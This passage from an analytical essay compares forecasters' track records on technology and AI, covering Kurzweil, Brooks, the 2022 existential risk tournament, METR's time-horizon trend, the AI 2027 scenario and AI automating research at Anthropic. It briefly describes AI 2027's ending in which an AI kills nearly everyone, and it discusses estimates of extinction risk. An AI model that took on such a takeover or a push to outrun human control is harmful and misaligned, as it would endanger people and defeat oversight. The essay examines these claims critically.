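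The economist Bryan Caplan has the best score in Luu's collection, having won all 23 of his public bets. Caplan mostly bets against other people's extreme forecasts. This is a good way to expose overconfidence, but Luu points out that someone using it would never predict a big change until it was already very likely, so a forecaster could have a perfect record and still have failed to predict the internet.

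Luu also checked some of Arb's marking and found it generous. Arb had counted one passage as unambiguously right, although it was a series of questions about whether computers would make sport less interesting. Yet Luu accepts that the three novelists would beat the futurists he assessed, even with the novelists' near misses counted as failures. The gap between "fine" and dismal therefore comes partly from how the predictions were marked and partly from who made them.

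### Six ways to score Kurzweil

Kurzweil's predictions are the best test of how much scoring methods affect the results, because several people have scored the same book. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he made long lists of predictions for 2009, 2019 and later. He reviewed those for 2009 in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010) and found only three of 147 wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reproduces another of his self-assessments, which splits the predictions into 108 items. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, recruited volunteers to check the predictions independently and reported the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013).

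| Who marked | Predictions | Share right or mostly right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, counting 108 | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, counting 147 | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong alone | 10 for 2009, picked at random | 50% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers, from a different website | 172 for 2009 | 30% |
| Luu | 59 from Wikipedia, for dates up to 2019 | 7% |

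Even the number of predictions depends on who assesses them, because one paragraph can contain several claims. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer counted these as two predictions and judged the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got credit for predicting that local roads would mostly stay the same.

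Assessors disagreed about Kurzweil's prediction that by 2009 cables would be disappearing, and that mice, microphones, displays, printers and "the occasional keyboard" would communicate by short-range wireless. Kurzweil himself marked it correct, because wireless devices were spreading and he had never said that cables would be completely gone. Armstrong called it weakly true, although his own desk was full of cables. One of his readers objected that only microphones had clearly gone wireless, while displays clearly had not. Luu, who worked from a shorter summary on Wikipedia, marked it wrong because cables had not come close to disappearing even in 2022.

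Kurzweil, Luu, Armstrong and Armstrong's reader judged the prediction that cables "are disappearing" differently, though they largely agreed on how many cables there were. Kurzweil took the phrase to mean that the process had begun, and Luu took it to mean that the process was well advanced. Armstrong gave credit for the general direction, but his reader wanted most of the listed devices to fit. Kurzweil could have prevented the argument by predicting, for example, that more than half of the printers sold in 2009 would be wireless.

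Kurzweil's grading of his own predictions is hard to defend. He had predicted that people would create most text by dictating it to a computer. He called this "partially correct" because dictation apps for phones had become popular in December 2009, though he admitted that they did not produce most text. To support his claim that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing, he included a picture of a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also counted 12 predictions as "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a few years.

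Kurzweil has a better argument for leniency about dates. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil says that if a computer first passes in 2033, he will lose the bet but his picture of the future will have been essentially right, since his critics expected it to take centuries or never happen. A thirty-year forecast that was only four years late would be impressive. But he doesn't say how late a prediction can be and still count as "essentially correct", and without a limit, a forecast never has to be judged wrong.

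The predictions for 2019 did worse. Armstrong divided them into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers marked them. According to Karnofsky, 52% of the marks were flatly "false", and marks on the false side outnumbered those on the true side by almost three to one. About 12% were "true". Luu instead averaged the marks for each statement and found that only three of the 105 came out as "true". Both calculations are correct, but only Luu's measures how many predictions came true in a typical marker's judgment. The volunteers agreed completely on five statements, all of which they judged false.

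Strict marking can also hide a forecaster's best insight. Kurzweil predicted that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019. Luu marked the prediction wrong because of the "and", since genetic algorithms, which improve programs by a process like natural selection, never became that widely used. But neural networks did, and few developments foreseeable in 1999 have mattered more for AI. A commenter on Armstrong's results thought Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change, but had done much better on software such as speech recognition and translation. If so, his record supports his forecasts about AI more than his promises about nanobots and the end of ageing.

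### The founders of AI and the twenty-year forecast

Some of the boldest early forecasts about AI came from the researchers who founded the field. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on problems such as using language, forming concepts and getting machines to improve themselves. Seventy years later, researchers are still working on some of those problems. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines the proposal along with four other predictions.

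Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written a program that proved theorems in logic, predicted in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer beat the champion in 1997, 29 years after the deadline. AI systems have recently proved important theorems, more than half a century late. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

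The people who made these predictions were leading experts with working programs, and they were still wrong. Their programs solved small, tidy problems. Predicting from this that machines would do any work a man can do was speculative, though it may not have felt that way to people who had just seen a machine prove a theorem.

The early sceptics did better in the medium term. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in a 1965 paper for RAND that the methods of the time would soon stall, and they largely did. But he also mocked the chess programs of the day, and one beat him in 1967.

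In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala proposed a scheme for judging AI predictions and analysed 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI, made from 1950 onwards and collected by the Singularity Institute. More than a third of the forecasters predicted that it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the date of their forecast, which was the most common answer. A date that close makes a forecast exciting, but people may have forgotten it, or the forecaster may have retired, before anyone can check it.

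Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of other people. This result became well known, but AI Impacts later found, and the two agreed, that it came from misreading a spreadsheet column. They thought the column recorded who was an expert, but it recorded how each forecaster had reached a date. When AI Impacts grouped the forecasters by occupation, people working specifically on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. The difference doesn't show which group knew more, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

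The clustering of predictions at 15 to 25 years ahead is good evidence that many forecasters did not calculate their dates from anything, but it doesn't show that the most recent predictions are wrong. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, everyone who said "in 15 to 25 years" between 2005 and 2015 will have been right, whatever their reasons. Legg's 2011 estimate of an even chance of AGI by 2028 falls within the cluster.

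### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks deserves credit for publishing predictions that anyone can check, which sceptics seldom do. On 1 January 2018 he posted tables of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and he has reviewed them every year since. He labelled each predicted event "no earlier than" a certain year, "by" a certain year, or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. He marks the predictions himself, using colours to show whether each was accurate, too optimistic or too pessimistic.

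In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks marked seven more predictions in the summer of 2026, before their dates had arrived. Most of these early judgments look safe. He had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, which he recalls offended some people in 2018. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. He had also predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, and Brooks doesn't believe it could then grow fivefold in a single year. No robot can yet reliably help an elderly person out of bed or carry a parcel from a van to the inside of a front door.

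Brooks's one clear failure among the seven is his prediction that tourists would be taking short trips to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026. One of the two companies in the business has not flown since June 2024, and in January 2026 the other announced a two-year pause. Brooks introduces this prediction as one of two that proved correct, but a few paragraphs later concedes he was too optimistic.

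The other six early calls are all "no earlier than" predictions, which come true if nothing happens. New technology is usually late, so a forecaster could build an excellent record by predicting "no earlier than" some date for everything an industry hopes to build. Brooks's predictions were more informative than that when he made them, because he publicly contradicted companies that were promising much earlier dates. But they still count as correct if the event happens much later than the date he gave. He now considers his dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, "wildly optimistic", and still expects to mark both as "not wrong".

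Brooks's predictions about driverless taxis show how the definition of "driverless" can decide whether a prediction counts as correct. For his prediction about 50 cities, he agreed to count services like Waymo's, in which staff can step in remotely when a car gets stuck. That made it easier for the prediction to fail, but he would have been right under either definition. He had also predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a restricted area. Waymo appears to offer one already, but Brooks stresses that its cars are not truly driverless, because three separate groups of people help them. He created a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what he said would take longer but are not what people had originally promised, and he wants to count such predictions as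 accurate.

Brooks has a reasonable case for not counting cars that rely on remote help, since companies in 2018 promised cars that would need no help. A passenger in a car with nobody at the wheel may still feel that Brooks's prediction failed. His 2018 table did not say whether remote help was allowed, and he scores his own predictions, so he decides whether these cars count.

None of the dated entries in the tables concern mathematics or programming, the two fields in which AI has advanced fastest, so the tables omit Brooks's 2017 mistake about programming. His AI entries are mostly about robots, including a robot as attentive and faithful as a dog, which he does not expect before 2048. His record is therefore strong evidence about machines that have to work in streets and homes, but very little about software.

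### The 2022 tournament

The fairest comparison of bold and cautious forecasters comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which both answered the same questions. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear war or pandemics. The organisers wrote the 172 questions in advance, so nobody could choose afterwards which predictions to count. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's report *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* compares the two groups.

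Both groups badly underestimated AI. The figures below are the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
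| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes together favour the experts, but by much less than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that would apply if the questions were independent. The rapid improvement of language models lies behind all four outcomes, so the real margin is perhaps closer to that of one question than of four.

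The results on climate technology suggest another reason for caution about the experts' lead on AI. Superforecasters and experts both expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts were further off. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields but more accurate only on AI, so their lead there may owe as much to optimism as to knowledge.

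Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal. The median did slightly better than assuming no change but did not beat extending the trend. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

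The same people also estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100. In the tournament's first report, published in 2023, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause it, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For extinction from any cause, the figures were 1% and 6%. The organisers had hoped to use accuracy on the short-term questions to judge whose long-term estimates deserved more trust, but they found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy and how high they rated the long-term risks.

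More results will come in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The question has a clear resolution criterion, although it measures one philosopher's opinion.

### Where each camp has earned trust

Neither camp's record is good enough for people to accept its forecasts on authority. The bolder forecasters have recently been closer on what AI software will be able to do within a few years. Superforecasters and experts both expected too little, Brooks was badly wrong about programming, and Kurzweil's best predictions were about software. This advantage is fairly new, since forecasters as bold as Simon were wrong about AI for decades. It may not outlast the methods behind the current progress. The AI Futures Project has also begun to grade *AI 2027*, but over months instead of decades.

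Sceptics have a better record of predicting when machines will work reliably in the physical world and when many people will use them. Robots, electric cars and space tourism arrived later than enthusiasts promised, and Asimov's hovering vehicles never came. The bolder forecasters are probably a better guide to whether AI will be able to design a new drug next year, but the sceptics are a better guide to when pharmacies will stock it.

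Neither record is much evidence about the risk of extinction, because both camps expect humanity to survive. If people are still alive in 2100, that will favour a forecaster who gave extinction a 0.38% chance over one who gave it 3% by a factor of only 99.62/97, or about 1.03. Surviving the three years between the tournament and its first results is even weaker evidence.

Forecasters' accuracy on other questions about AI tests only some of the judgments needed to predict whether it will cause extinction. For AI to cause extinction, it would have to become powerful enough, it would have to act in a way that could kill everyone, and people would have to fail to stop it. Questions about test scores and mathematics medals bear on the first condition but hardly on the other two.

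The superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI, which still gives them reason to reconsider their estimates of extinction risk. Suppose one of them had seen a 20% chance of sufficiently powerful AI this century and a 2% chance that such AI would cause extinction, for an overall risk of 0.4%. Faster progress might raise the first figure to 80% and the overall risk to 1.6%. Even if such AI were certain to arrive, the risk would be only 2%, still below the AI experts' 3%. The remaining gap reflects different views about what such an AI would do and whether people could stop it, which none of the 38 questions covered.

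## How far a measured trend can be extended

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters failed to beat a rule that extended existing trends. The rule had to hold for only three years, and each answer concerned the same quantity as the trend. People who forecast superintelligence often extend a trend for longer and then draw a conclusion about something the trend doesn't measure. Many of them start from METR's chart of time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) notes that this chart has been called "the most important chart in the world".

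### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with tasks mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a clear goal, and a program can check whether it was met. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable timing, it uses an estimate. AI agents then attempt every task several times.

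The agents usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results. In an analysis of its own method, METR (2026) gives a formula that amounts to this:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is one half), and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, h was about 12 hours, and a β of about 0.56 roughly matches its results. With those values, the model's chance of success reaches 80% only for tasks that take a person about an hour or less.

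METR reports the 50% level partly because higher levels are hard to measure. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones would ruin the estimate.

People often misread these figures. A horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. The 50% is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks close to its horizon in length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are also new to each problem, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

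### The 2026 figures

The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which introduced a larger set of 228 tasks. The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
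| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The range for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. None of its 228 tasks took longer than 30 hours. Of the 31 that took eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

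Near the top of the scale, a few tasks can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as solved by Opus 4.6, which is better than it really did, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because the fitted curve no longer had to allow for odd failures on easy tasks, so it dropped more steeply. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cut the estimate to about 7 hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 did extremely well on a handful of public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those problems.

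METR published a new version of its task set in November 2026, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The full title of its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a work week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. The work-week figure is imprecise because most of the human times in the new set are estimates. When METR compared such estimates with real timings in its older set, 80% were within a factor of four of the true length.

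The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis, treating the human completion times in different ways. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR had overestimated every task's length by 50%, every horizon would be 50% too long, but the growth from one model to the next would be the same. An error that affected only the long tasks would be more serious because it would change the growth rate. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled testers, those tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not check this and has asked METR for the data.

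The doubling time also depends on the starting year. In January 2026, with a new set of tasks, METR calculated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The last two figures had been 165 and 109 days with the older tasks, so part of the apparent speed-up in early 2026 came from changing the tasks.

Doubling the time horizon may also be harder at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, whereas outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easy range in the two years between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could have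 made progress in that period look faster than it was. The easy range can't explain the later growth from one hour in February 2025 to about 40 hours in November 2026, which is a little over five doublings in 21 months, or one every four months.

### The extrapolation formula

If the doubling time stays constant, extending the trend takes one line:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

H(t) is the predicted horizon t months from now, H0 is the horizon today, and d is the doubling time in months. Going from 10-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks is a sixteenfold increase, which takes four doublings, or 16 months if d is 4 and 28 months if d is 7.

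The formula was quite accurate for 2026 when d, the doubling time, was set to four months. Starting from about 5 hours in November 2025, it gives 40 hours a year later, which is roughly what METR found. A doubling time of seven months gives only 16 hours.

In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, had to choose between the long-run growth rate and the faster recent one. The long-run rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised that to 24 to allow for the recent speed-up, and gave an 80% chance that the result would be below about 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and by March Cotra thought the forecast "much too conservative". The November figure is at the top of Cotra's range. Cotra was an expert who knew the data well, but the forecast was still too cautious because the past data contained two growth rates and the formula gave no basis for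 choosing between them.

The choice matters far more if the doubling time is itself changing. Suppose each doubling takes r times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

d × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

months in total. The table starts from a horizon of 10 hours and a first doubling of four months.

| Horizon reached | Each doubling takes 10% longer | Doubling time constant | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
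|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours (a work month) | 19 months | 16 months | 14 months |
| 2,560 hours (over a work year) | 46 months | 32 months | 23 months |
| 10,240 hours (about five work years) | 64 months | 40 months | 26 months |
| Infinite | never | never | 40 months |

The three assumptions give dates for the first milestone that differ by only five months, not much longer than one doubling takes. METR's uncertainty about a single strong model is at least that large, so a year or so of new data could hardly distinguish the assumptions. By the third milestone, the dates differ by more than three years. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total never exceeds 40 months, however many doublings it includes.

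People fail more often at long tasks than at short ones. If an AI's success rate fell no faster with task length than a person's, no task would be long enough to give the person the advantage, and the AI's horizon would be infinite. A contributor to the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* considers growth to an infinite horizon plausible, but admits that the trend behind it is noisy and was not statistically significant across companies until Opus 4.5.

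It is unclear from METR's own data whether the doubling time keeps shrinking. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that constant doubling fitted much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 so far in 2025, which suggests that it was shrinking steadily. But Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months for November 2026, or about 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days METR had calculated in January. These figures cover different tasks and periods, so they don't prove that acceleration has stopped. They fit a single change of pace around 2024 about as well as they fit a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

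### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known attempt to turn this trend into a dated forecast. Its authors included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. Its story, the forecasting models behind the story, and the data that went into the models deserve very different amounts of trust.

The forecast used real data. METR had just reported that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019 and about every four months since 2024. At the time, the best model could do tasks of about 15 minutes with 80% success. The forecast also used scores from RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning research skills.

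The models estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of a company's best engineers faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. One method extended the time-horizon trend to the length of task such a coder would need to handle. The forecasters had to guess that length, and their guesses ranged from about a month to many years. The other method estimated when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, then added time for each remaining gap between the test and a real job, such as working in a very large body of code. Both methods also allowed for AI speeding up its own development.

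"AI 2027" describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that has superhuman coders by March 2027 and superintelligence by about the end of that year. It presents this as one plausible path. Several of its authors thought a later date was more likely than not, but people remembered 2027 because it was in the title.

The scenario's website said that if the trend kept speeding up, AI would by March 2027 have 80% reliability on software tasks that take skilled people years. The formulas above show how much this forecast depends on the rate of speed-up. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, 24 months of constant four-month doublings gives 16 hours. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the result is about 100 hours, or a few weeks of full-time work. If each takes 15% less, it is about 4,000 hours, or two years. The measurements in April 2025 supported the 15-minute starting point and,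 more loosely, the four-month doubling time, but they could not distinguish a 10% reduction from a 15% one.

### The critique, the revision and the grading

In June 2025 a writer known as titotal published a long critique of the timeline models after working through their code. The critique mainly targeted the version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. That version carried roughly the same weight as constant doubling, and titotal thought very little had been offered to justify it.

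Because that curve reaches infinity on a date set only by d and r, the forecast barely depends on its main measurement, the length of the tasks AI can do today. Suppose the best AI model in early 2025 had managed one-minute tasks instead of 15-minute ones, and that the first doubling takes four months. Two-year tasks would then arrive about 16 months later if every doubling took four months, but only about three months later if each doubling were faster than the last.

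The critique made several other complaints. When titotal ran the model's assumptions backwards in time, the curve did not match METR's record of earlier years. In the other method, the careful fit to RE-Bench scores hardly affected the forecast, because most of the predicted time came from the authors' guesses about the gaps. A chart that the authors had circulated widely did not come from the model.

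Lifland replied in detail, accepted several of the points and corrected the model, but he still defended growth faster than a constant doubling time would produce. He and his co-authors had argued that the step from one-month to two-month projects is probably smaller than the step from one day to two days, since someone who can manage a month's work already has most of the skills for two. This argument is reasonable for people, but Fithian's later result does not so far support it for AI, because difficulty kept rising steadily with the logarithm of task length above 30 minutes.

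In December 2025 the project released a new model that put full automation of coding roughly three years later than the old model had. The project changed the date mainly because it now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. That expectation was an assumption, while the measured trend had, if anything, become steeper. The dates have kept moving, and Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes the project's recent updates as once again projecting a singularity "fairly soon".

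The scenario also made checkable predictions for 2025. In August of that year, a commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the scenario predicted AI would score 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, by the end of the month. The best score was about 75%, up from 64% when the scenario appeared, so AI had made about half the predicted gain.

Early in 2026, the authors graded all their 2025 predictions. The quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. They were grading their own work, but the 65% figure is easier to believe because it is unfavorable to them. At that pace, the superhuman coders predicted for March 2027 would arrive around March 2028, and superintelligence in the first half of 2029. A scenario published in 2025 that was a year or two early would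 still be unusually accurate for a technology forecast, but it would be a poor basis for a decision that depended on the year.

The evidence for 2026 is more favourable, but people disagree about it. Mowshowitz, who expects superintelligence to go badly, says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that events have moved several months ahead of the scenario. He relies on METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, probably in large part because of AI. Naam thinks the scenario overstates what AI can do in real work by a factor of more than a hundred. Both can be right, because Mowshowitz is looking at the pace of research at one company, while Naam is looking at the tasks that AI can finish reliably.

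### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR designed its older tasks to be neat, so that people and AI agents would get the same instructions and a program could mark the results. Most jobs are less neat. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that its performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provided a much better test, using work that OpenAI's researchers give to agents. The agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

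In OpenAI's own research, the 50% horizon was probably about two to four hours, compared with about a work week on METR's tasks, which is ten to twenty times longer. If the horizon on real work is growing as quickly as the test scores suggest, doubling every 3.6 months, AI would close that gap in 12 to 16 months, so the gap would delay a forecast without refuting it.

Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a task AI can do in real work with 80% success. Faisal gives the results as about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The METR-style horizons for the same models were 41 and 33 times longer, and the *AI 2027* curve was more than 110 times longer. OpenAI's real-work horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than either the METR-style trend or the *AI 2027* curve would predict.

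These ratios are weaker evidence against *AI 2027* than they look. If the scenario is 111 times too high and the benchmark estimate is 33 times too high, the scenario exceeds the benchmark estimate by a factor of only about 3.4, which is fewer than two doublings, or about six months. Most of the gap is between performance on tests and performance on real work, and would remain even if *AI 2027* had predicted the test results perfectly. Naam also had to estimate the METR-style horizons from ECI, an index that combines many tests, because METR had not measured them directly.

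The 80% standard also exaggerates the gap. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections readers have raised, and their effect can be estimated with METR's formula. A model might have a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%. If 15% of the requests it gets at work are impossible, perhaps because someone left out a necessary file, it has to succeed at 16 out of 17 of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. On the fitted curve, it does that only for tasks of up to about five minutes, so its 80% horizon falls from an hour to five minutes even though its ability hasn't changed.

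This doesn't make it true that AI can already do a week of anyone's work. Real requests do leave things out, and an employee who notices the missing file and asks for it is doing part of the job. But nine minutes is about as misleading as one week if people take either figure as a general measure of what AI can do. OpenAI's 46% is more useful than both because it describes real tasks and is less sensitive to a few hopeless ones. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to show whether AI's performance on real work will keep falling further behind its performance on tests.

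### Whether the causes of the trend will last

Time horizons have grown because companies spent more on computing, found better training methods and, more recently, used AI to help with the research. The formula includes none of these causes. Kurzweil's curve for the price of computing kept holding because engineers replaced each technology that reached its limits, but nobody can be sure they will find the next replacement.

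One cause of the recent growth, the shift of computing toward training in reasoning, has a clear limit. If this training rose from 5% to 50% of the computing used, roughly as the AI Futures Project expected, its share grew tenfold. From there the share can at most double, and after that the training can grow no faster than the total computing budget. Anyone who thought this training caused the four-month doubling time had good reason to expect a slowdown in 2026.

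No clear slowdown had appeared by November, possibly because AI's help with research has taken over from the older causes of progress. Mowshowitz summarises METR's study of Anthropic as finding no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. That is important evidence, but outsiders can check little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

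The trend may become impossible to measure before it ends. A doubling every 3.6 months means a tenfold increase each year, which would take the horizon from 40 hours in November 2026 to 400 hours a year later and 4,000 a year after that. To time people on a 4,000-hour task, METR would have to employ them for two years. Sarma and colleagues note that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, and METR had to replace its tasks even sooner. From now on, the longest horizons will depend increasingly on estimates of how long tasks would take people, so a forecaster could keep extending the line without ever learning whether the trend had changed.

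These worries are fairly mild for a forecast of a year or so. The companies have already paid for much of the computing they will use, and the trend has continued despite at least one prediction that it would slow. After three years at the recent rate, the horizon would be a thousand times longer. Nobody has shown that the causes of the trend can sustain that rate for so long, and a small change in the doubling time would change the result enormously.

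### Claims that the trend does not measure

Even a perfect forecast of time horizons would cover only software tasks with checkable answers. The conclusions drawn from such forecasts are usually about other abilities, such as running a research programme or taking over the world.

METR tested part of that step in its November update. Its researchers asked AI models that could do a week's programming to design new tests for METR's own work, a task that calls for judgment about what is worth measuring. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

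The same update contained signs that judgment is improving too. According to Faisal, METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. But METR has so few tasks of this kind, all marked by hand, that it can't yet say how fast judgment is improving. Nobody can calculate a doubling time from a change in a verbal grade.

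OpenAI is careful about a similar step, from more experiments to proportionally more discoveries. In September 2026 it announced in an earlier post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were also writing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI had every reason to talk up its progress, but it warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with those measures, because research has many other possible bottlenecks. It also said that people still choose which ideas to pursue.

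The claim about extinction is even further from anything METR measures, because a time horizon, however long, doesn't show what an AI would try to do. *AI 2027* illustrates this with two endings that share the same trend and the same superhuman machines. AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 if OpenBrain's leaders press on in late 2027, but humanity survives if they slow down to make their AI safer.

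## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

In both endings of *AI 2027*, AI takes over most of the research that produces better AI. Newport calls this a trope, and critics often call it science fiction, but parts of it are now measurable: how much code AI writes, how much research it leads, how fast the whole research process runs, and whether that speed is rising. An intelligence explosion depends on the last of these, which is also the hardest to measure. Most public figures for 2026 come from one company, Anthropic.

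### Code and research

In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

These figures show that programming at Anthropic has changed completely, but they are weak evidence of the code's value. An agent may write a long program where a person would have written a short one, or write code for an experiment that nobody would otherwise have bothered to run. Earlier in 2026, when Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code as before, the company said that eightfold was almost certainly an overstatement of the real gain, according to the news site Tokenfeed. In a survey, 130 employees put the gain at about fourfold, which Anthropic also thought was somewhat high.

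The share of research that AI leads is a better indicator of whether AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which might overrate a model's contribution. The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

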